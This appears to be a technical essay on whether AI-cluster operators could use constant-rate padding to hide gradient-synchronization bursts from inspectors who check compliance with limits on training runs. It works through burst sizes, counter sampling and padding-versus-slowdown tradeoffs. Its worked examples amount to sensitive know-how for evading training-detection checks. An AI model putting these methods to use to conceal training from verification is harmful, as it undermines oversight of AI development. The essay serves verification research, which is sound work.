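# Constant-rate shaping of cluster interconnect traffic to hide gradient synchronization

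## Synchronous training, network inspection and traffic shaping

Constant-rate shaping hides when a network link carries real data. The sender always transmits at one fixed rate, delaying data that arrives faster and filling gaps with dummy bytes, so an eavesdropper measures the same traffic rate whether or not anyone is communicating. The method comes from secure communications, but someone running a cluster of AI chips could also use it to hide what the chips are doing.

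When a cluster trains a large language model, thousands of chips repeatedly compute and then combine their results, so the traffic between them comes in synchronised bursts. An outside inspector checking the operator's declarations might recognise training from these bursts without reading any of the data. An operator who wanted to train in secret might try to hide them with dummy traffic. How hard that would be depends on where the bursts come from.

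### One training step

A language model uses a fixed procedure to combine text with a long list of numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Training adjusts the parameters to improve these predictions, repeating the same cycle at every step.

In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers in order and compare the model's predictions with the actual next tokens. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first and compute how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. These values make up the gradient. Each group of chips has processed different text and holds a different gradient, so the groups add their gradients together. Every group then uses the sum to make the same update to its copy of the model, so all copies are identical when the next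 step starts.

The size of the gradient is the number of model parameters times the bytes per number, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on how training turns into network traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a paper on a small prototype of a network check for AI clusters, calculates the size for DeepSeek-R1. With 671 billion parameters at two bytes each, the gradient is 1.34 terabytes in every step.

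In synchronous training, no chip starts the next step until the combined gradient has arrived, so the slowest chip sets the pace for all of them. Step length varies considerably. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use steps of about two-thirds of a second to two seconds, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin use ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for a very large model. Both figures are modelling assumptions. Step length also changes during a run, because an overheating chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours.

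### Splitting the work across chips

A large model does not fit on one chip, and training it on one would take far too long. Engineers split the work across chips in four main ways, usually combining several.

Data parallelism gives each chip, or each group of chips, a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. The copies exchange gradients once per step. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer, so the chips in a group must exchange partial results several times per layer. Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive blocks of layers to different chips, which send intermediate results (activations) to the next block in the forward pass and the gradients of those activations to the previous block in the backward pass. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks (experts). Chips that hold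 different experts exchange tokens before and after each expert layer.

Activations are much smaller than gradients, but a chip has to send them far more often, and the rest of the group can do little until they arrive. Avesani and colleagues give the size of activations as the product of the number of texts in the batch, the tokens per text, the numbers that represent each token, and the bytes per number. Eight texts of 4,096 tokens, with 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, make about 270 megabytes.

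That difference largely decides which network carries what. A cluster has a scale-up network, which in the words of AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) "binds GPUs into one compute resource", typically within a server or a rack. It also has a scale-out network of switches and links between racks, which engineers call the fabric. Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025), in *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, an Internet engineering draft that has since expired, give rough figures for the delay each kind of split can bear:

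| Split | What the chips exchange | Tolerable delay | Where the traffic usually goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients, once per step | Hundreds of milliseconds | The fabric, once the copies fill more than one rack |
| Pipeline | Activations between neighbouring blocks of layers | Tens of milliseconds | Either network |
| Expert | Tokens, from every chip to every other in the group | Milliseconds | Scale-up if the group fits, otherwise the fabric |
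| Tensor | Partial results inside every layer | Tens of microseconds | Scale-up |

The last column describes usual practice, which operators can change. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a layout on four machines of eight chips in which each tensor group and each data group fits inside a machine, so only pipeline traffic leaves it. In a run on 64 chips, Li and colleagues found that larger tensor groups sent more gradient traffic between machines. A run on thousands of chips has too many copies of the model to fit in one rack, so its gradients have to cross the fabric. Gradients are still a small part of the total, since tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the bytes Li and colleagues measured. An instrument on the fabric would therefore miss most of a training run's traffic but still capture the gradient traffic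 that identifies it as training.

Serving, where a finished model answers users' requests, has no backward pass and no gradients. According to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), serving largely reuses the communication patterns of the forward pass. As a result, two copies of a model that answer different users don't need to communicate, whereas two copies in a training run must exchange gradients at every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin base their whole check on this difference.

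The claim holds between copies of a model but not within one. The chips that jointly run a single copy exchange data constantly, and a copy can span many servers. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes how DeepSeek spread one serving unit over four servers to process prompts and over 18 to generate answers. An inspector who draws the boundary around each server would therefore find heavy traffic in honest serving, so the boundary has to go around a whole copy.

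Timing also differs. Serving software adds and removes requests each time the model produces a token, so Kimpson and colleagues model the power draw of serving as broad noise with no fixed period. They chose the noise's strength without measurements from a real data centre.

### All-reduce and all-gather on four chips

Two operations account for most of the gradient traffic. An all-reduce sums data from many chips and gives every chip the result. An all-gather collects pieces of data from different chips and gives every chip the full set.

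Take a toy model with four parameters and four chips, A to D, each with its own copy. After the backward pass each chip has a gradient of four numbers:

| Chip | Its own gradient | After adding, one position per chip | After all-gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 0, 3 | 6 | 6, 4, 5, 7 |
| B | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 6, 4, 5, 7 |
| C | 0, 1, 3, 1 | 5 | 6, 4, 5, 7 |
| D | 3, 1, 1, 2 | 7 | 6, 4, 5, 7 |

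The all-reduce covers all the steps from the second column to the last. Facebook (2021) divides it into two phases, a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. In the reduce-scatter, chip A gets the total for the first position (1 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 6), chip B gets the total for the second, and so on. The all-gather then gives every chip all the totals. All four chips now hold 6, 4, 5, 7, divide by four to get the average, and make the same update.

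If the chips pass these numbers around a ring, each one sends three numbers in the first phase and three in the second, six in all for a gradient of four. Li and colleagues give the general rule: with *d* copies, the traffic is the size of the gradient times 2(*d* − 1)/*d*. For four copies the factor is 1.5, and for a thousand it is 1.998. So the bytes each chip sends hardly depend on how many copies take part. The model's size fixes them, and a burst of the same size comes back at every step. (Low-communication training, in which groups work alone for many steps and combine results rarely, breaks this pattern.)

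Fully sharded data parallelism, a common variant, spreads the traffic over more of the step. Each chip stores only a slice of the parameters, so it has to all-gather the rest before it can compute, and it takes part in a reduce-scatter of the gradients afterwards. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained their test models this way, so their cluster sent data between servers in the forward pass as well as the backward pass.

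### Why an inspector might only count bytes

Governments may want to halt the development of more powerful AI models without switching off existing ones. One example goal in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is to check that known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size, because the computing used in a run is sometimes a proxy for how risky the resulting model is. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise treat a run above a set number of arithmetic operations as a violation that inspectors would need to detect. Under rules like these, a data centre could serve customers and remain in compliance, but it would be in breach if it started a training run above the limit.

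The line between training and serving is not entirely clean. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did, consists mostly of generating text, with a little conventional training mixed in. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a check on network traffic would stop reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may one day have to cover serving and the later stages of training.

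An inspector could check what a cluster is doing by looking at the code and data on its chips. Operators will resist this, particularly if the inspector works for a rival state, because the same access would let the inspector steal the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) therefore surveys only methods that could protect models, data and code from theft. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al.) calls the conflict between openness and secrecy the central political challenge for some international AI agreements.

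An inspector can check content without the operator handing it over. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that records a time and a hash (a short code computed from the data that reveals nothing useful about it) for all traffic in and out of a data centre. The inspector can later demand that the operator show which declared job produced a given hash. Dummy traffic would probably be a poor disguise here, since the operator would have to account for the dummy bytes too. But the fabric itself carries enormous volumes of traffic, and Cankaya thinks an inspector could check only random samples there. A much simpler check ignores content and records only how many bytes pass and when, and padding could fool it.

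The inspector could take those measurements at three points. A tap on a wire copies the signal between two machines and can time each burst very finely. Counters in switches and network cards keep running totals of bytes and packets, which a program reads at intervals. A device on a rack's uplink, which connects the rack to the fabric, meters all traffic entering or leaving the rack and can also cap it.

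Network taps and uplink devices both miss some traffic. Taps work best on optical fibre, where a simple splitter diverts some of the light. Tapping the copper cables inside a rack requires active electronics and help from the equipment makers. Cankaya also points out that some of Google's clusters connect more than 9,000 chips before any traffic reaches the scale-out network, so an entire frontier training run could finish without its traffic crossing a tap at that level. An uplink device has the same problem on a smaller scale because it can't detect traffic that stays within the rack.

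Counters are cheap, but they sit in the operator's own equipment, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software version "trivially spoofable". They are also slow. The prototype read them every 15 seconds, so training showed up on its graphs as a steady line of about 2 gigabytes a second, with no bursts. Smoothing out the bursts therefore helps the operator only against an inspector whose instruments are fast enough to follow a single training step. An inspector with slow counters can still recognize training by the volume of traffic.

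### Padding and shaping

Padding is dummy traffic that a sender adds to hide when it sends real data (the payload) and how much it sends. Constant-rate shaping keeps total traffic at a fixed rate by delaying payload and adding padding as needed. Randomized shaping instead varies the rate randomly, either by following a random schedule or by adding random amounts of padding.

These ideas are much older than AI clusters. Military link encryptors filled the line with meaningless cipher between messages, because a sudden rise in traffic can reveal an operation even to someone who cannot read the messages. Anonymity networks, which relay messages through several computers so that an observer cannot match senders with recipients, have used dummy messages for a similar purpose. Both usually protected traffic that was small relative to the line's capacity. Padding suits a training cluster less well,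 because its operator has paid for very fast links that the gradients can fill.

Lowering the constant rate reduces padding but can lengthen each training step, as an invented example shows. Suppose a link carries 30 gigabytes of gradients in the last 0.3 seconds of each one-second step, at 100 gigabytes a second. Its duty cycle, the share of the step during which it carries payload, is 30%. If the operator fixes the rate at 100 gigabytes a second, the gradients are not delayed, but the link carries 100 gigabytes per step to deliver 30. The padding ratio, all bytes sent divided by payload bytes, is 3.3. If the operator halves the rate, the gradients take 0.6 seconds to send. Assuming the chips cannot compute in the meantime, the step grows to 1.3 seconds, and the padding ratio falls to about 2.2.

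Constant-rate shaping hides when gradients cross a link and exactly how much gradient data is sent, but an observer can still measure the stream's rate, which sets an upper limit on the payload rate.

How far an inspector can trust the network signal depends on how much training time an operator loses by shaping the traffic, how much extra bandwidth the padding uses, and whether the shaped cluster then looks like one that serves users. An operator could pay for the lost time and extra bandwidth and still fail to make the cluster look like one that serves users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin roughly estimate that a group of chips in a large training run exchanges about 100 gigabytes a second with other groups, while a group that serves users needs about one megabyte a second.

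## Measuring the traffic that would have to be hidden

A group of chips that averages 100 gigabytes a second could be sending a steady stream or short bursts separated by long silences. Padding would add little traffic to the steady stream but a lot to the bursts. The two cases differ in how much data each burst carries, how often the bursts come, and the duty cycle. The size of the model and the layout of the run determine how much data each burst carries. The burst frequency and duty cycle also depend on the hardware and the operator's choices, and several teams have measured them on real clusters.

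### Size, period and duty cycle

Written out in full, the ring all-reduce rule gives the bytes that each of *d* copies sends in every step:

2 × parameters × bytes per parameter × (*d* − 1)/*d*

The factor of nearly two is one reason Avesani and colleagues distinguish the gradient's size from the traffic it causes. A copy that spans 72 chips sends the same total, because each chip holds one seventy-second of the gradient and exchanges it only with the chips that hold the same slice in the other copies.

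A rack may also hold several copies of a smaller model. Its chips can then add up their gradients over the scale-up network and send only the sum across the fabric. In *Rail-only*, a proposal for a cheaper training network, Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023) calculated that with 64 copies spread across two groups of 256 chips, about 98% of the all-reduce traffic stayed inside the groups. For traffic on the fabric, *d* is therefore the number of racks that take part, however many copies each rack holds.

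Fully sharded training all-gathers parameters and reduce-scatters gradients. Each operation transfers parameters × bytes × (*d* − 1)/*d*, so the total equals that of an all-reduce if parameters and gradients use the same number of bytes. To save memory, chips often discard the gathered parameters after the forward pass and gather them again for the backward pass, which raises the volume by half. The traffic comes layer by layer through most of the step.

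The period of the bursts is the length of a training step. Li and colleagues estimate it by adding the computing time, the communication time and the time chips wait for work to reach them through the pipeline. They put computing at about eight arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Across eight models of 1.5 to 145 billion parameters, most of their estimates were within about 5% of the measured values. Someone who knows the model, the hardware and the batch size can therefore predict the period fairly well, but the operator chooses the batch size. Doubling the text per step doubles the computing time but not the size of the gradient, so an operator can roughly halve the duty cycle this way, at least until larger batches stop helping the model learn.

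An example cluster has 64 racks of 72 chips each, 4,608 chips in all. Each chip has a 400-gigabit-per-second fabric link, which carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, so a rack can send 3.6 terabytes a second. Each rack trains one copy of a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek-R1, with two-byte gradients and a ten-second step.

The gradient is 1.342 terabytes. With 64 copies, each rack sends 2 × 63/64, or 1.969, times that amount per step, which is 2.64 terabytes, and receives as much. At full speed this takes 0.73 seconds, a duty cycle of about 7%. The fabric carries no gradients for the remaining 9.27 seconds of the step. Averaged over the whole step, a rack sends 264 gigabytes a second, the same order of magnitude as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rough estimate of 100 gigabytes a second.

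### Checking the example against real hardware

Racks of 72 chips exist, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Wang and colleagues give its scale-up speed as 7.2 terabits a second per chip, 18 times the speed of the example's fabric link. The example's 400-gigabit link is also ordinary. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 Nvidia H100 chips with one such link for every chip. The newest hardware is faster. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, by Nvidia engineers Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), describes network cards that run at 800 gigabits a second, which would halve the burst to 0.37 seconds.

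Real links run below their nominal speed. On a 64-server test with 400-gigabit links, Khashab and colleagues measured at least 377 gigabits a second on 99% of chip pairs. At that speed the example's burst lasts 0.78 seconds. With a conventional Ethernet set-up, the median pair reached only 300 gigabits a second, and some pairs fell to 25. Because an all-reduce has to wait for its slowest link, a badly tuned network could stretch the burst to many times the 0.73 seconds it would take at nominal speed.

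Ten seconds is near the top of the range of measured step times. Khashab and colleagues report 0.67 seconds for a small stand-in for DeepSeek-V3 on 16 servers and 2.95 seconds for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 64 servers. Konishi and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a benchmark. Their throughput figures imply steps of about 12 seconds on 256 chips and 8 to 9 seconds on 512 and 768 chips, assuming GPT-3's usual 2,048 tokens per training sequence.

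The example is weakest on memory. It puts 9.3 billion parameters on each chip, while Konishi and colleagues put 2.7 billion on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also stores several extra numbers for every parameter. The example therefore needs chips with far more memory than an H100. A cautious operator might split each copy of the model across two racks, which would halve the gradient traffic per rack but send the traffic between the two halves over the fabric.

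The table changes one assumption at a time. It counts only gradients and gathered parameters, and every row except the last keeps the ten-second step.

| What changes | Sent per rack and step | Time at full speed | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.64 TB | 0.73 s | 7.3% |
| 800 gigabits a second per chip | 2.64 TB | 0.37 s | 3.7% |
| Each copy spans two racks | 1.30 TB | 0.36 s | 3.6% |
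| Fully sharded, parameters gathered twice | 3.96 TB | 1.10 s | 11.0% |
| Four-byte gradients | 5.28 TB | 1.47 s | 14.7% |
| Step of 2.95 seconds | 2.64 TB | 0.73 s | 24.9% |

Step length is the most important number here and the one an outsider knows least about. The burst would not fit into a 0.67-second step, so a model this large cannot run that fast on this hardware.

### What else crosses the fabric

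In the example the fabric carries only gradients, because each copy of the model fits in one rack. How realistic this is depends on where an operator puts the rest of the traffic, which is large. Li and colleagues measured a 99% share for tensor parallelism, while Wang and colleagues calculated a share of over 75% for models with 146 billion to a trillion parameters. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Huawei network design, reports that tensor parallelism accounts for 52.9% of the traffic of a mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters. Sequence parallelism, which splits long texts across chips, accounts for another 44.1%, expert parallelism for 1.5%, gradients for 1.3% and pipeline traffic for 0.1%.

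The three analyses disagree about the tensor share because the models and layouts differ. Gradients are a small part of the bytes in all three, and around 1% in the two that give precise shares. Li and colleagues probably understate the gradient share of a large run, since most of their experiments had only two copies. With two copies the factor is 1, about half its value in a large run.

Li and colleagues also obtained traces of five production training jobs, run on 384 to 1,664 chips, from a partner company that withheld the names of the models. Communication took up to 20%, 27%, 53%, 43% and 55% of the step time. These figures cover all communication, including any inside a server, so they are not duty cycles of the fabric. In the team's own experiments, tensor traffic took 85% to 99% of the communication time, and gradient and pipeline traffic together took only about 1% of the step time.

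Differences in parameters per chip and number of copies could explain the gap between that 1% and the example's 7%. The larger models in those experiments had about 2.4 billion parameters per chip and at most two copies. With the same parameters per chip and two copies, the example's duty cycle would also drop to about 1% if the step still took ten seconds.

In the GPT-3 benchmark on SAKURAONE, each copy of the model spanned 64 chips in eight servers. It did not fit into one fast domain, so the chips had to send pipeline traffic across the fabric. Konishi and colleagues profiled one chip and found that communication took 16.4% of the step with 256 chips and 19.3% with 512. Pipeline transfers accounted for about 90% of the time spent in communication operations, and gradient all-reduces for 4% to 5%.

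The chip was computing during roughly 70% of its communication time. The profile's shares for computing, communication and idling add up to exactly 100%, so the 16.4% communication share probably covers only communication that did not overlap with computing. If so, all communication together took nearly 60% of the step. Either way, the gradients moved over links that were already carrying other traffic for much of the step. An operator with this layout has fewer gaps in traffic to fill than the example suggests, although the larger payload also makes the cluster's total traffic more conspicuous.

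Expert traffic is less regular because a small component called the gate chooses the experts for each token as the token arrives. The amount that any two chips exchange therefore depends on the text, and nobody can calculate it exactly in advance. Li and colleagues still found considerable regularity when they measured this traffic in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each expert layer causes four exchanges per batch. The second reverses the first, because the tokens return to where they came from, and the backward pass repeats the two exchanges of the forward pass.

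The gate also learns to share the work evenly among experts, so the differences in traffic between pairs of chips shrank over the first 500 steps. Total volume rose over the same period because more tokens went to two experts instead of one. The team's predictions of expert traffic were off by 8% to 10%, compared with about 5% for ordinary models. I doubt that gap matters much for concealment, because the order of the layers still fixes when the exchanges happen and only their size varies.

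Expert traffic can be as large as gradient traffic. The Huawei model sends 51 gigabytes of expert traffic and 44 gigabytes of gradients. But it sends the expert traffic in 4,992 transfers of about 10 megabytes and the gradients in 64 transfers of about 712 megabytes, so the gradients would still stand out on a fabric that carries both.

The example therefore leaves out several things that a real fabric would carry or suffer:

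- Pipeline and expert traffic between racks would fill part of the gap between gradient bursts.
- Chips can send the gradients of the last layers while they are still computing those of the earlier ones. This stretches the burst and lowers its peak.
- Some steps run longer than others, so the bursts would not come exactly every ten seconds.
- Training jobs save their state regularly. Konishi and colleagues planned for checkpoints of several terabytes every hour and gave storage a separate network, but an operator without one would send them over the fabric.
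- Other jobs may share the racks, and their traffic would mix with the gradients.

### How regular real bursts are

Li and colleagues recorded the traffic that one chip sent while training a model with 145 billion parameters. Periods of traffic alternated with periods of computing in a regular pattern. The chip worked through the batch in small portions, and each portion produced one block of traffic in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. Every block contained several tensor exchanges and one pipeline transfer, and their durations stayed the same throughout training.

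This is good evidence that training traffic repeats, but weak evidence about gradient bursts on a fabric. The paper lists only one layout for this model, a single copy on 64 chips. A single copy has no other copy to exchange gradients with, so the trace probably contains no gradient exchange, and most of the traffic it does contain would have stayed inside a server.

Data from a Princeton research cluster of 319 chips are a better match. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, sampled every chip ten times a second in the autumn of 2024. Only seven of the 7,399 jobs in their ten-day data set ran on more than one server. One of those, probably AI training, used 16 chips in four servers, each with one 100-gigabit link to the rest of the cluster. For 12 hours, the job filled that link for two seconds at a time in a seven-second cycle, with almost no noise. The chips'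 computing load rose and fell in step with the traffic.

If each cycle contained one such two-second window, the duty cycle was about 29%. This is four times the example's, because four chips shared a link with a quarter of the speed that one chip has in the example. An inspector could also use the volume formula to estimate the gradient's size from the burst. Two seconds at 100 gigabits a second is 25 gigabytes. With one copy per server the factor is 1.5, so the gradient would be about 17 gigabytes, or some 8 billion two-byte parameters. That estimate could easily be wrong, because the job may have been fully sharded or may not have trained a language model, but knowing the burst size does narrow the range of possible model sizes.

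Larger clusters have produced fewer published traces. In the abstract of the @Scale talk *Alibaba HPN*, about a network that joins 15,000 chips, Alibaba's engineers describe training traffic as a small number of periodic bursts of around 400 gigabits a second on each server. General cloud computing produces millions of small flows below 10 gigabits a second. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), a paper on optical switches for AI data centres, similarly describes cloud traffic as predictable in bulk but random from moment to moment, and training traffic as predictable at fine scale too. Its own traffic profile comes from a model with 7 billion parameters on an idealised 400-gigabit network.

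There is also evidence that traffic patterns repeat within a single step. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) includes a real trace of a model with 18 billion parameters on 256 Nvidia A100 chips. The trace contains 65,870 moments when several transfers competed for the same links. These fall into 1,488 distinct patterns, so each pattern occurred 44 times on average.

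In *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million parameters, over a single 100-gigabit switch. They measured burstiness as a peak-to-mean ratio, the largest amount of traffic in any window of a given length divided by the average for windows of that length. For five-millisecond windows, the ratio exceeded 60. The number of bursts in each active period followed the number of layers, because the software sent each layer's gradient separately.

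ResNet-50 is about 27,000 times smaller than the model in the example, so its numbers do not carry over, but the peak-to-mean ratio still applies as a measure. In the example, a rack sends 3.6 terabytes a second during the burst and 0.264 on average, a ratio of about 14. The ratio stays at about 14 for any averaging window shorter than the burst and falls to 1 for a window of exactly ten seconds.

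Fully sharded training can remove almost all of the gaps. *Visualizing Dense and MoE Models IB Communication*, a personal web page by Zhang, plots the activity of InfiniBand ports over 20 training steps. With a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the chips overlapped communication with computing so well that the ports were almost never idle. With Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model whose steps took 1.44 seconds, clear gaps remained between the passes and at the end of each step.

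This benchmark was too short to support a general rule, but it is a real case of training without obvious bursts. An inspector who looked only for spikes could miss such a run, and the operator would need little padding to make its traffic constant.

### What slow counters record

A monitoring program calculates a rate by dividing the change in a counter between two readings by the time between them, so the result is an average that hides any variation within that interval. Kentik's *microburst detection*, a page from a company that sells network monitoring, gives the typical example of a link that runs at full speed for 50 milliseconds, which adds less than a tenth of a percent of the link's capacity to its one-minute average.

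For a periodic signal, the result depends on how many bursts fall between two readings, a number that varies by at most one between intervals. With the 0.67-second steps that Khashab and colleagues measured, every 15-second interval contains 22 or 23 bursts, so the graph varies by less than 5% and looks flat. That probably explains the steady line on the graphs from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype.

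In the example, which has ten-second steps, 15-second intervals would alternately contain two bursts and one, so the graph would jump between about 352 and 176 gigabytes a second per rack and repeat every 30 seconds. An inspector who knew the reading interval could recognise that a faster rhythm caused this zigzag, but several different step lengths would produce the same pattern. If the inspector read the counters every 60 seconds, each interval would contain six bursts and the line would be flat at 264 gigabytes a second.

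Readings are often taken many seconds apart. Sheinberg and colleagues list earlier studies of chip clusters that sampled every 15 or 100 seconds. When they plotted their own data at intervals of ten seconds, one second and a tenth of a second, the coarser plots lost the peaks and troughs. Konishi and colleagues had only 60-second readings for their network cards. Their busiest port averaged 22.6 gigabytes a second over a minute, out of a nominal capacity of 100 for both directions combined. They warn that the true peaks may have been higher.

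Khashab and colleagues describe switches and network cards that can report traffic at intervals between 100 microseconds and 10 milliseconds, and they use these reports to find faults. When one chip in an all-reduce falls behind, the healthy ports alternate between full speed and silence while they wait for it, and standard polling is too slow to catch this.

The example does not need such fine sampling. At ten readings a second, its burst would fill about seven readings out of every hundred and leave the others near zero. Sampling at that rate also takes little computing or storage. The Princeton tool used less than 1% of one processor core and about 1.5 gigabytes of storage per server each day. But the tool ran on the cluster's own servers, so an inspector would have as little reason to trust it as any other counter in the operator's equipment.

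## The fixed rate needed, its extra bandwidth and the training time lost

In the example cluster, each rack sends 2.64 terabytes of gradients in 0.73 seconds, and its fabric links then sit idle for the rest of a ten-second step. To keep traffic constant, an operator has to choose one rate for the whole step. At a low rate the gradients arrive late, and the training time lost depends on what the chips can do in the meantime.

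Three quantities determine the extra bandwidth and the training time lost: the time *C* that the chips spend computing in each step, the payload *V* that a rack sends per step, and the fixed rate *R*.

### When the chips wait

If the chips stop computing while they exchange gradients, a step takes *C* + *V*/*R*. The rack sends at rate *R* throughout, so in one step it sends *R* × (*C* + *V*/*R*) = *RC* + *V* bytes. Only *V* of those are payload. Dividing by *V* gives the padding ratio:

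1 + *RC*/*V*

The term *RC* is the amount of data the link sends while the chips compute, all of it dummy data. The waiting time as a fraction of the computing time is *V*/(*RC*), the reciprocal of the ratio of dummy to real data, so the operator can't make both ratios small. At a padding ratio of 2, the link sends one dummy byte for every real one, and the chips wait as long as they compute. To cut the waiting to a tenth of the computing time, the operator has to send ten dummy bytes for every real one.

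In the example, *C* is 9.27 seconds and *V* is 2.64 terabytes. The last row of the table assumes that the chips can compute while they send:

| Fixed rate per rack | Length of a step | Compared with 10 seconds | Padding ratio | Dummy data per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 3.6 TB/s | 10.0 s | No change | 13.6 | 33.4 TB |
| Half, 1.8 TB/s | 10.7 s | 7% longer | 7.3 | 16.7 TB |
| A quarter, 0.9 TB/s | 12.2 s | 22% longer | 4.2 | 8.3 TB |
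| A tenth, 0.36 TB/s | 16.6 s | 66% longer | 2.3 | 3.3 TB |
| 0.285 TB/s | 18.5 s | 85% longer | 2.0 | 2.6 TB |
| 0.285 TB/s, full overlap | 9.27 s | 7% shorter | 1.0 | None |

Going from full speed to half speed seems worthwhile, since it halves the dummy data and loses 7% of the training time. Below a quarter of full speed, the tradeoff worsens quickly. A run that would take 90 days takes 97 days at half speed and 149 days at a tenth.

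The operator could recover the lost time by adding racks, so that each computes on less text per step. At half speed, six more racks (9% more hardware) would be enough. At a tenth of full speed, it would take about 230 racks instead of 64, because sending the gradients alone takes more than seven seconds and leaves less than three for computing. Below roughly 0.27 terabytes a second, adding racks cannot bring the step back to ten seconds.

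Putting more text into each step reduces the slowdown, up to a point. With twice the text, a fixed rate of a tenth of full speed adds 34% to training time instead of 66%. The padding ratio rises from 2.3 to 3.5, because the link spends longer sending dummy data between exchanges.

The dummy data may not require new links, since the racks already have them. But at full speed the 64 racks would together send 230 terabytes a second into the fabric all day, compared with an average of 17 terabytes a second without padding. The fabric would have to deliver all of this without congestion, which would slow training further.

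A constant rate makes irregularities easier to hide. If a chip overheats or the run stops to save its state, *C* grows temporarily and the link sends more dummy bytes, so the traffic rate doesn't change. With the rate fixed at half the link's speed, a one-minute pause adds 108 terabytes of padding per rack.

At a given rate below full speed, jobs that communicate more need less padding but lose more time. A job might spend 40% of its step sending over the fabric at full speed, which is within the range Li and colleagues reported for all communication in production jobs. Sending at a constant full rate gives it a padding ratio of 2.5. At half speed the ratio is 1.75 and steps take 40% longer, and at a tenth of full speed the ratio is 1.15 but steps take 4.6 times as long. The Princeton job, which filled its link for two of every seven seconds, would have a ratio of 2.25 at half speed and steps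 29% longer.

Shaping is therefore cheap in time for jobs that rarely use the fabric and cheap in bandwidth for jobs that use it constantly.

### When the chips compute while they send

Most training software tries to move data while the chips are still computing, because an idle chip is expensive. With perfect overlap, a step takes the larger of *C* and *V*/*R*. The operator can then choose *R* = *V*/*C*, so that sending the payload takes exactly as long as the computing. The link always carries payload, so there is no padding or delay. In the example that rate is 0.285 terabytes a second, about 8% of full speed. For the job that communicates 40% of the time, it is two-thirds of full speed.

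An operator who gets this far has constant-rate traffic with almost no overhead. The training data also reach the chips faster than in the original ten-second step, but this is due to the overlap, not the shaping.

In practice, the payload can travel during only part of the computing time, say *W* seconds. A step then takes *C* plus any amount by which *V*/*R* exceeds *W*. The lowest rate that causes no delay is *V*/*W*, and at that rate the padding ratio is *C*/*W*.

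### How much of the traffic can overlap

Gradient synchronization overlaps fairly well with computation, because only the update at the end of a step depends on the summed gradients. *CommFuse* (Karim, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a weak dependency. The chips can add up the gradients of the last layers while they are still computing those of the earlier ones. *ZEMA* (2026), a paper on a new rule for turning gradients into parameter updates, describes software that collects finished gradients into buckets and sends each bucket as soon as it is full. In that paper's tests, this saved 59 milliseconds per step by changing the timing of the transfers, without changing what the chips computed.

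This puts an upper limit on *W*. Of the eight arithmetic operations per parameter and token that Li and colleagues count, two belong to the forward pass, four to the backward pass, and two to recomputing forward results that the chips discarded to save memory. The chips do the recomputing during the backward pass, so that pass takes about three-quarters of the computing time, or 6.95 seconds in the example. The lowest rate without delay is then 0.38 terabytes a second, with a padding ratio of 1.33. (A short tail remains, because the first layer's gradient is ready only when the backward pass ends. With 60 layers and evenly spread work, it would last about a tenth of a second.)

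But chips often can't hold a whole batch in memory. They process it in portions, called microbatches, and add up the gradients as they go. A parameter's gradient is complete only after the last portion, which is why *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) has the exchange wait for the last portion's backward computation. *W* shrinks accordingly:

| Portions per step | Time available for overlap | Lowest rate without delay | Padding ratio |
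|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.95 s | 0.38 TB/s | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.32 s | 1.14 TB/s | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.87 s | 3.04 TB/s | 10.7 |

With eight portions, the overlap is of little use for this purpose, because the lowest rate that avoids delay is already 84% of full speed. The operator could exchange gradients after every portion, but this would send eight times the payload and so save no bandwidth.

To use the forward pass as well, the chips would have to start the next step while gradients were still in transit and make their updates with older values. *ZEMA* includes a limited trial in which one of the two quantities that the chips add up came from the previous step. The step time changed by one millisecond, which was within the noise, and the method needed extra memory. The trial is weak evidence about a shaped link, though, because with ordinary overlap nearly all of that exchange already ran during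 computation, which left little time to save.

Fully sharded training is more likely to be able to spread its traffic over the whole step. If the chips gather the parameters twice, two-thirds of the payload is sent during the backward pass. Without recomputing activations, that pass also does about two-thirds of the arithmetic, so a constant rate suits both passes. In the example, the rate would be 0.43 terabytes a second, for a payload 1.5 times as large.

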